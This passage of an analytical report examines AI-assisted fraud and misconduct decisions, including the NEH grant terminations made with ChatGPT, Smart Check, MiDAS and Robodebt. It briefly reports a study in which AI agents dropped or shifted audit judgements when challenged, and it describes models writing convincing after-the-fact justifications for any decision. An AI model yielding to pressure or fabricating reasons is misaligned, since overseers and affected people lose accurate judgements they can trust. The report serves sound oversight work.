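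*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found both opportunities and tensions through follow-up interviews and surveys. Kim and colleagues summarise the tensions as being between efficiency and concerns about fairness and accountability.

Kim and colleagues' experiment at the ICML 2026 conference compared a ban on language models with a rule that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text. Acceptance rates differed by only half a percentage point. The experiment didn't test AI as a critic, because the permissive rule didn't allow AI to criticise the paper or the reviewer's judgement. But 36.5% of surveyed reviewers under that rule admitted at least one forbidden use. An official with access to an AI critic may likewise ask it what to decide, even if that is forbidden.

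### Models that share errors

An AI critic is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that prepared the case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared flaws. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even good forecasts have correlated errors.

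Outside forecasting, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the fund buys a better model, it may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a second model may miss a larger share of them.

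The fund should use a model from a different developer as the critic and give it the original documents instead of the first model's summary. It should not treat three models that agree as three independent opinions.

### When the AI and the official disagree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If each of the three is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right 89.6% of the time, with an average of 1.32 human judgements per case. A majority vote of three people would be equally accurate, but it would take an average of 2.32 judgements even if the third person judged only when the first two disagreed.

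Berger and colleagues use a rule that accepts any answer on which a person and the AI agree. On six sets of real data, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements. It works best when the AI is about as accurate as the people and makes different mistakes. The fund shouldn't use this rule for debarments, because a person and the AI can make the same mistake.

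The fund can adopt the part of the rule that deals with disagreement. The fund first records the official's draft and the AI's objection in their original form, before the official replies, because a model may drop its objection under pressure. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) found that AI agents' audit judgements shifted when someone challenged them, and that the shift depended on whether the challenger had a stake in the outcome. The study covers only one fictional client and a judgement with no defined right answer, but an official defending a draft does have a stake.

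If an objection could change the finding or the penalty, a second person then examines the disputed point. They see the evidence and both arguments, but preferably do not know which argument came from the AI. The official can correct other errors, such as a wrong date, alone. The named decision-maker still decides, but has to answer the second person's view in writing. The fund also keeps a record of the outcome and the reasons for it.

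Neither the official nor the second person should settle the disagreement by averaging. Suppose the official proposes two years' debarment and the AI recommends four on the grounds that the director deleted emails. Three years would be wrong whether or not the director deleted them, so the second person has to find out. If the dispute is about whether there was any misconduct, a compromise is even worse, because halving a four-year debarment would punish a grantee whose misconduct the fund hasn't proved.

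## Deciding, giving reasons and hearing the affected party

After a second person has settled the disputed points, the decision-maker still has to decide. In the invoice case, an official at the hypothetical fund must sign, change or reject the draft decision against the research institute.

She needs legal authority, meaning that the fund's rules give her post the power to debar a grantee and nobody else uses that power in her name. She also has to know the evidence herself. She can't read all 1,500 relevant documents, but she can read the 30 or so that the findings rest on and those that contain evidence against them. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over fees at a livestock market, the US Supreme Court allowed assistants to sift and analyse evidence but held that the official who decides must consider it. An AI search could do some of that sifting on the same condition.

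The institute needs to know what the fund accuses it of and have time to reply before the official decides. It also needs to be able to appeal to people who took no part in the decision. If waiting would let more money disappear, the fund can suspend payments first and hear the institute soon afterwards, provided the fund already has evidence to justify the suspension.

Finally, the official has to give the reasons that actually led her to the decision. A language model makes it much easier to fake such reasons.

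### Why a rationale written afterwards is not a reason

A language model can write three fluent paragraphs in favour of debarring the institute and, if asked, three more in favour of clearing it. Suppose it can produce a convincing justification for 98% of correct decisions and 94% of wrong ones. A convincing justification is then only 1.04 times as likely for a correct decision as for a wrong one, so it is very weak evidence that the decision is correct.

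One way to test whether a stated reason is the real one is to ask what the official would do if it turned out to be false. Suppose she debars the institute because the supplier denied issuing the invoices, and the supplier then finds them in its own files. If she would keep the debarment and ask the model for a different paragraph to justify it, the denial was not her real reason, because losing her real reason would require her to reconsider.

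After decisions have been made, a language model can write 1,000 separate justifications in an afternoon, and the result looks as if someone had considered each case. People invented reasons after the event long before language models existed, but a person would need weeks to write that many and might notice along the way that some made no sense.

The fund can still let AI help with the writing. The official first notes her finding on each element of the allegation and the documents that persuaded her. The model turns the notes into readable prose, and she deletes anything she did not rely on. If the fund keeps the dated notes, an appeal panel can check that she recorded her reasons before the model wrote the text.

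### The humanities endowment's grants

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, writers and institutions learned that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, had ended their grants, together worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how this happened.

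Normally, outside experts review NEH applications, staff make recommendations, a council advises and the agency's chair decides. The agency had rarely ended a grant early. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only "a couple" of cases in about two decades, and in the examples he remembered, grantees had broken the terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated the connection of grants awarded since January 2021 to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A". Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Neither had experience in government or in administering grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay",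 and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox next went through the grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A", looking for more to end. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no, include an explanation and stay under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

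Asking whether something relates "at all" to a broad, undefined idea encourages the answer yes. ChatGPT linked DEI to an edition of ancient Roman laws because the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also linked DEI to a whaling museum's plan for an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton. NEH staff had already judged that the grants in this group were not connected to DEI, so each yes was a disagreement between a person and an AI. Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" instead of sending those cases to someone who could read the application, as a careful institution would have done.

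Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but in the same email he wrote that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding any of them. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. For those grants at least, the rationale fails the test of a real reason, because the outcome stayed the same after McDonald pointed out that it showed no DEI component.

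DOGE staff drafted the termination notices, sent them from an address outside the agency and typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. In one version, they cited the President's agenda and asserted that the grant failed to comply with its terms, but they named no failure and gave no reason specific to the grant. They also wrote that "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification process impossible, so grantees had no chance to reply first. One grantee, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had $60,000 for a book about a temple theft. She alleges that the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it.

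Grantees and scholarly associations sued in May 2025. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of the decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT or showed how anyone had chosen the grants. After the judge ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more. Without that order, the grantees might never have learned about the prompt.

### What the court decided about AI, and what it didn't

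On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on several grounds, each of which depends on AI to a different degree.

| Ground | What the judge held | What AI had to do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Congress gave the power over these grants to the NEH's chair, and DOGE used it without any right to | Nothing, since DOGE would have lacked the power whatever method it used |
| Freedom of speech | The government ended grants because it associated them with DEI or with the Biden administration | ChatGPT applied the DEI test that Fox chose, but singling out Biden-era grants needed no AI |
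| Equal protection | The government selected grants by race, religion, sex and other protected traits | Many of ChatGPT's rationales rested on such traits, and so did Fox's keyword list |

The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the President's directives and reduced spending. It also argued that the dispute was about contracts and so belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon replied that the grantees were relying on the Constitution and on the limits of DOGE's powers, not on their grant agreements. She answered the argument that the government need not subsidise every kind of speech by saying that Congress may set limits on a funding programme but had done the opposite here. In the law that created the NEH, Congress directed it to support work on minority and tribal cultures, among others.

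McDonald testified that he had been the "final decider", but the judge called his name on the notices a "fig leaf". She gave his testimony little weight because his own email contradicted it and he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

The government also suggested that any viewpoint discrimination was attributable to ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

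Her ruling about AI is therefore fairly narrow. An institution that adopts an AI's classifications has to answer for them as its own, but she did not rule out using AI to review grants. She also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that its users wanted reasons to end grants, which is plausible, but nobody tested it. Even if ChatGPT had identified every DEI-related grant correctly, the government would have lost, because people without authority would still have ended grants for the views those grants seemed to express.

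The ruling also leaves open whether officials may end grants after reading only a short description, which is the question that matters most to other funders. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make decisions, courts can set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Some of the grantees had brought a claim on this ground, which would have addressed the question more directly. McMahon did not decide it, because the grantees had already won on other grounds and it was unclear whether her court had the power to hear it. The American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, overstated the result when it announced that she had granted judgment "on all counts".

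The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. According to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, she also ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and prohibited it from spending the money on anything else. Some grantees may still go unpaid, because she wrote that getting an order to enforce payment might require a separate suit in the Court of Federal Claims.

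It was not clear whether the government planned to appeal when the Associated Press reported the ruling that evening, in a story carried by WTOP. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, which put the deadline in early July 2026. Anyone relying on the ruling should first check the court's docket, number 25-cv-3657, for an appeal or a stay. Feldesman calls the ruling an important precedent on AI, but one district judge's decision does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

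### European law on automated decisions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

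Article 22 protects people, not organisations. If the fund debarred the research institute automatically, the institute could not invoke it. Its director probably could if the fund also barred him by name. The World Bank is an international organisation with legal immunities, so it generally follows its own rules instead.

An institution can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision after the AI. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated a score for how likely an applicant was to repay a loan, and a lender then rejected the applicant. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender did not know how the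 score was calculated and the agency had not refused the loan.

The same reasoning would probably apply to a fund that buys fraud scores from a vendor and suspends almost every researcher who scores above 0.9. The fund's best answer would be to show that its officials reject wrong scores, for example by testing them with planted errors.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would help the customer understand the result. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result could be enough. A fund could similarly tell a researcher that the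 system would not have flagged a cost claim if the claim had included a delivery note.

The credit agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company making that argument must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for uses that it classes as high-risk. Institutions that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the institution for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

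However, many integrity decisions seem to fall outside the high-risk list. The list includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so it could cover a welfare agency's fraud model. But an ordinary research grant is probably not an essential benefit, and the list does not mention debarring a firm from public contracts. A research misconduct case might still be covered if a university used AI to decide whether to dismiss the researcher, because the list includes certain decisions about employees.

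These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the listed uses, such as benefits and employment, and the later one for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

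### British and US federal rules

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, allows most significant automated decisions as long as they don't rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The institution must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so it is still automated if an official approves it without reviewing it. Debarment from public contracts has its own procedure under the Procurement Act 2023. A minister must notify a supplier before adding it to the debarment list and then wait eight working days, during which the supplier can ask a court to suspend the decision.

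US federal law contains no general right to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision. But agencies must explain their decisions, and in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court required the explanation to be genuine. Before debarring someone from federal grants, an agency must normally give notice, allow 30 days for a reply and decide in writing on the greater weight of the evidence. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, also requires agencies to test and monitor AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights. Agencies must have people oversee such AI and offer those affected a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to comply and allows waivers. A grantee can't enforce it in court.

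None of these laws ensures that an institution decides carefully. An institution could comply with most of them and still send a respondent a vague accusation with no documents, so it needs its own rules on what to disclose.

### What the respondent should receive

The respondent needs to know exactly what the fund believes and why before it can supply facts missing from the file, such as the reason a delivery went to a different building.

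| What the fund sends | In the invoice case | What it may hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The allegations | Each element, with the invoices, dates and rule concerned | Nothing |
| The evidence | The invoices, bank records, the supplier's reply and whole email threads | The informant's name, if the case stands without it, and other grantees' data |
| Exculpatory evidence | The repair record, emails that chase a delivery, and any doubts the supplier expressed | Nothing relevant |
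| The AI's part | Which tool did what, the search log, the estimate of what the search missed, and errors that people corrected | The vendor's code, and the thresholds for flags that the fund doesn't use as evidence |

Reading whole email threads matters because an AI search tends to return single passages. A director's message reading "just get the invoices done" looks bad alone, but innocent if the previous message complains that the supplier still hasn't sent them.

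The exculpatory row is the hardest for a respondent to check, because a respondent can't ask for a document it doesn't know about. The search log helps by showing what investigators searched for. If the institute sees that they searched for "fake invoice" but never for the name of the partner laboratory that received the equipment, it can ask them to run that search.

How much the fund must disclose about the AI depends on how it used the AI. If an AI flag only led an investigator to open the file, and the findings rest on bank records and emails, the respondent can contest that evidence directly, so the fund need only disclose that an AI flag started the inquiry. But if the AI's output is itself evidence, such as a program's conclusion that someone edited a signature, the respondent needs to know the program's method and error rate, and needs a copy of the file it analysed so that the respondent's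 own expert can test the conclusion.

### Disclosure and evasion

Anti-fraud staff reasonably worry that disclosure teaches people how to cheat. If the fund announced that it flags any invoice above $10,000 without a second quotation, some grantees would split a $19,000 purchase into two of $9,500. If 20 more cases of misconduct went unnoticed each year as a result, the fund would lose $1.8 million a year, using the earlier example's figure of $90,000 per missed case.

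This is a good argument against publishing thresholds, but a much weaker one against showing a respondent the evidence in its own case. The institute already knows what is in its emails and bank statements. It may learn that the fund phones suppliers and checks serial numbers, but these checks are hard to defeat even for someone who expects them. Random checks are even harder to defeat, because knowing that they exist does not help anyone avoid them.

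Secrecy also makes an institution's mistakes harder to correct. The editors of the Roman laws could have answered ChatGPT's rationale in one sentence if anyone had shown it to them. A funder that keeps its methods secret loses such corrections and may repeat an error across hundreds of cases before an appeal reveals it.

Some information is both important to the defence and useful to cheats. Consultants who advise many firms could piece together a fund's methods from several disclosures. The fund could follow the approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and show such material to an independent reviewer, who decides how much of it the respondent needs. If the reviewer concludes that the respondent can't answer the case without the material, the fund has to disclose it or decide without relying on it.

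### What replies change, and what silence means

In the World Bank's public-sector projects from fiscal years 2007 to 2025, most of the written explanations that respondents sent to the suspension and debarment officer (SDO) led to no change.

| Outcome of the explanation | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change to the recommended sanction | 151 | 77% |
| Lighter sanction recommended | 40 | 21% |
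| Case withdrawn | 4 | 2% |
| Total | 195 | 100% |

The 151 don't show that most replies had no merit, because the SDO who reviews an explanation has already recommended a sanction and may sometimes be anchored to it. The Sanctions Board, which reviews cases afresh, imposed a lighter sanction or none on 63% of the respondents who contested their cases, though often after a hearing. The Bank could learn more by having a second officer reread a sample of the 151 without knowing the original recommendations.

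Another 446 respondents sent no explanation. If their arguments had been as good as those of the respondents who wrote, about 100 of them would have received a lighter recommendation or had their case withdrawn. Their arguments would probably have been weaker on average, but even at a quarter of that success rate, about 25 respondents would have had a better outcome if they had written.

Explanations are separate from formal appeals. An innocent firm can have good reasons not to contest a sanction, so the World Bank's 425 uncontested sanctions, half of its total of 850, are not necessarily confessions. Suppose a small supplier expects to earn $30,000 from Bank projects over the next two years, and a lawyer would charge $50,000 to contest a two-year debarment. The supplier would lose money by contesting even if it were certain to win. Other firms may have closed, may not understand the notice,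 or may no longer have the records they need.

Silence could still be weak evidence of guilt. Suppose 80% of guilty respondents stay silent and 60% of innocent ones do. If the file alone makes guilt 70% likely, silence raises this only to about 76%. The institution doesn't know the real percentages, and if innocent respondents tend to be smaller and poorer, they might even be more likely than guilty ones to stay silent. It is therefore safer to give silence no weight. In the extreme case of the humanities grants, most grantees never went to court themselves, but their silence did not make the terminations lawful. The Authors Guild sued on behalf of all of the roughly 1,400 affected.

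An institution may need a rule that uncontested sanctions take effect, because otherwise a respondent could block a case by ignoring it. But when nobody contests the evidence, someone should test it more thoroughly, for example with an AI that argues the respondent's side. The institution should record such cases as "uncontested", not as "misconduct confirmed". Otherwise, a scoring model later trained on its past cases would learn from hundreds of unchallenged findings as if they were confirmed.

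### A model statement of reasons

Suppose the institute in the invoice case did reply. The statement below is short, but the institute could contest every part of it, and an appeal panel could check each finding against a document.

> I have decided to debar the institute from the fund's grants for two years and six months. Rule 14 of the grant rules gives the head of grant integrity the power to do this.
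>
> The institute claimed $60,000 for laboratory equipment on three invoices. I find it more likely than not that the institute submitted the invoices, that they were false and that its director knew this. The director signed the claim of 12 March, with the invoices attached (document 114). The supplier, which we contacted through the company register, denies issuing them (letter of 2 May). The institute's bank records show no payment for the equipment (document 871). On 27 February the director asked the bookkeeper by email to make up three invoices in the supplier's name (document 5220).
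>
> I also considered the evidence in the institute's favour. A repair record mentions a centrifuge (document 640), but the serial number belongs to one that the institute bought in 2019. In its reply of 4 June, the institute argued that the supplier had deceived the director. I do not accept this, because his email shows that the invoices were his idea. The institute also objected that our notice mentioned "repeated warnings" from the accountant, when there was only one. That is correct, and I have relied on only one.
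>
> The case began with a letter from an informant, not with an AI flag. An AI tool then searched 100,000 documents and selected 2,000. Investigators read all of these and a random 1,500 of the rest, and estimate that the search found 88% of the relevant documents (95% range: 72% to 97%). Another AI tool compared my draft with earlier decisions and questioned the four years I had proposed. I read those decisions and agreed that four years was too long. I have read every document cited here, and the findings are mine.
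>
> In the closest earlier case, the fund debarred a grantee for three years. That grantee did not repay the money. The institute has repaid all of it, so I have taken off six months.
>
> The institute can appeal within 60 days to the appeal panel, whose members took no part in this case. It already has the evidence file and the search log, and can ask us to run further searches.
>
> Anna Moreau, head of grant integrity

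## Testing the workflow before use and auditing it afterwards

An appeal panel that checks one decision against its documents can't tell how often the workflow behind that decision produces errors. The fund can find out only by testing the workflow before relying on it and auditing it afterwards. A positive here is a case with real misconduct or, in the welfare examples, an application or claim that really needs investigating.

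### Four stages of testing

Each stage exposes more people to the workflow's errors than the one before, so the fund should move to the next stage only when the results are good enough.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed cases with known outcomes | Whether the workflow reaches sound conclusions on old files | Misconduct that nobody investigated, or new kinds of fraud |
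| Shadow test on live cases | Error rates on current files, at the real base rate | How officials behave once they see the AI's output |
| Limited pilot with a comparison group | Whether decisions improve compared with the old process | Rare errors, and errors that appear only on appeal |
| Gradual release | Rare errors and slow changes | What would have happened without the AI, unless some cases still go through the old process |

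Testing the workflow on closed cases requires few resources and harms nobody, but the case files can easily reveal the outcome. Staff have to remove everything that arrived after the original decision, such as an appeal ruling. A language model may also have been trained on a published decision, so unpublished cases make a better test.

In a pilot, the fund could randomly assign 400 cost claims to the new workflow and 400 to the old one. Reviewers would then judge a sample from each group without knowing which workflow had handled which claim. The pilot should start with steps that the fund can undo, such as requests for documents, because 400 claims are too few to rule out a rare but serious error. If the new workflow wrongly suspended one grantee in every 500, the pilot would have a 45% chance of containing no such case.

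The fund also has to test the people and the AI together. Suppose the model flags 80 of 100 real cases, the staff who do quick checks keep 68 of those, and investigators establish misconduct in 51. The model's recall is 80%, but the workflow's is 51%. Raising the model's recall to 90% would raise the number of established cases to about 57, and so would training the staff to keep 76 of the 80 flagged cases. A test of the model alone wouldn't show the benefit of training the staff. It would also overstate the harm from wrong flags, because people clear many of them before they affect anyone.

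### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. At the time, caseworkers chose which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find real problems in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The fullest accounts are Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which draw on code and results that the city shared with journalists.

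Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged those who scored above 0.56. It left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

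The city then ran what amounted to a shadow test on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in which experts re-examined the flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

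"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, and Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

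The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted wrongful investigations to burden each group equally. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, making one of these measures equal generally leaves others unequal.

To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose 1,000 past cases include 200 non-Western applicants, of whom 120 were worth investigating, and 800 Western ones, of whom 380 were. Half of all the cases were worth investigating, so if nationality made no difference, the non-Western group would have 100 such cases. The standard method gives each of the 120 a weight of 100/120, or 0.83, and each of the other 80 a weight of 100/80, or 1.25. It adjusts the Western cases in the opposite direction, so that both groups have the same rate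 of cases worth investigating in the data the model learns from.

This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it.

Reweighting can also do harm that is hard to notice. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which every label was correct. When real cases were more common in a minority group than in the majority, reweighting made the model miss an extra 6% of the minority's real cases. These extra misses accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality, and overall accuracy hardly changed. An auditor therefore has to check both missed cases and false alarms in each group.

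### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at identifying those who needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

The model had learned from data in which problems were very common, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra flags. Raising it would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. For example, if 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women (about 22% more), a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

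It isn't clear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which made a comparison impossible. The city's plan in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* was for staff to check the applications the model labelled. Both accounts could be partly right if people reviewed the model's flags but nobody independently chose whom to flag. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone would have given the city a proper comparison.

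In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city's register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the claim that it can pick out applications better than staff.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that the city went back to a process its own tests had found biased. The city has promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

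Critics had objected before the pilot began. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality could still leave migrant women, for example, worse off. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge people by predictions from past data. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better testing could have addressed de Zwart's first objection, but whether a city should profile applicants at all is a political question.

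Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, says that Amsterdam won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. According to the Algorithm Register's entry *Discharge advice tool*, though, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to select the tax relief requests that qualify, and an official makes the final decision.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a much cruder system, MiDAS, for almost two years before switching off its automatic fraud findings. The $47 million system started in October 2013. A state report described it as designed to work "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016).

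MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records, but it spread a person's earnings evenly over each quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 every week. If they had truthfully reported no income after losing the job, the system could flag them for fraud.

The flag triggered a questionnaire, then a fraud finding, a notice and the collection of money. A judge noted in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) that people could have carried out most of these steps. But according to the complaint summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2018 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS made every fraud finding until August 2015. Claimants had ten days to answer the questionnaire, and the system treated a failure to reply as fraud. Some questionnaires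 went to online accounts that people no longer used. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment.

Some of these allegations did not hold for the four remaining plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* In 2023, a federal appeals court found that they had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. It also held that two agency supervisors were immune from the suit.

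The errors came to light when claimants challenged the findings and their lawyers discovered that the state had no evidence for them. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from a review of 22,427 findings the computer had made. A wider review by the agency covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 (70%) and led to $20.8 million in refunds, according to an AP story carried by Michigan Public (2017). The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

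Most of the unappealed findings were therefore wrong. An agency that counted only successful appeals would have missed all of these errors.

The State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay a further $20 million to settle a class action, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that only about 3,200 people shared the money, partly because the state's supreme court had excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015. The same court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. Michigan also passed a law that bans fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

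### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, its Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. ACS, the country's professional body for computing, explains that the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and spent the other six on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The system then automatically raised a debt for the benefits.

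The government had used algorithms to look for overpayments before, but Robodebt had no human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Robodebt also went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people would have needed very old payslips to prove their innocence.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

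These errors soon became known. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the averaging and oversight agencies held several inquiries, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. People who won at a tribunal could escape their debts, but the method stayed in use. Public criticism was intense by the end of 2016, yet the government continued for almost three more years.

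In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. It settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion and cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging. A public inquiry reported in 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the inquiry's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

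### Auditing the grants that nobody flagged

Michigan and Australia mainly accused innocent people, who could complain. If the hypothetical fund's model misses misconduct, the fund may never receive a complaint, so it has to check grants that the model did not flag.

The fund has so far assumed that its model catches 80 of 100 real cases (a recall of 80%) and that the other 20 are among the 9,425 unflagged grants. Suppose investigators confirm the 80, and auditors check 300 randomly chosen unflagged grants and find no misconduct.

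The highest rate of misconduct that is still reasonably consistent with this result is the rate *r* at which 300 clean grants in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *r*)^300 = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 1%

One per cent of 9,425 is about 94 missed cases. Recall could therefore be as low as 80 / (80 + 94), or 46%, though this is the pessimistic limit rather than the best estimate. If only 20 cases were missing, auditors would have about a 52% chance of finding none, so the clean result is only weak evidence for either figure.

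A sample of 1,500 would narrow this considerably:

| Grants checked | Misconduct found | Missed cases, upper limit | Recall, lower limit | Time at two hours each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
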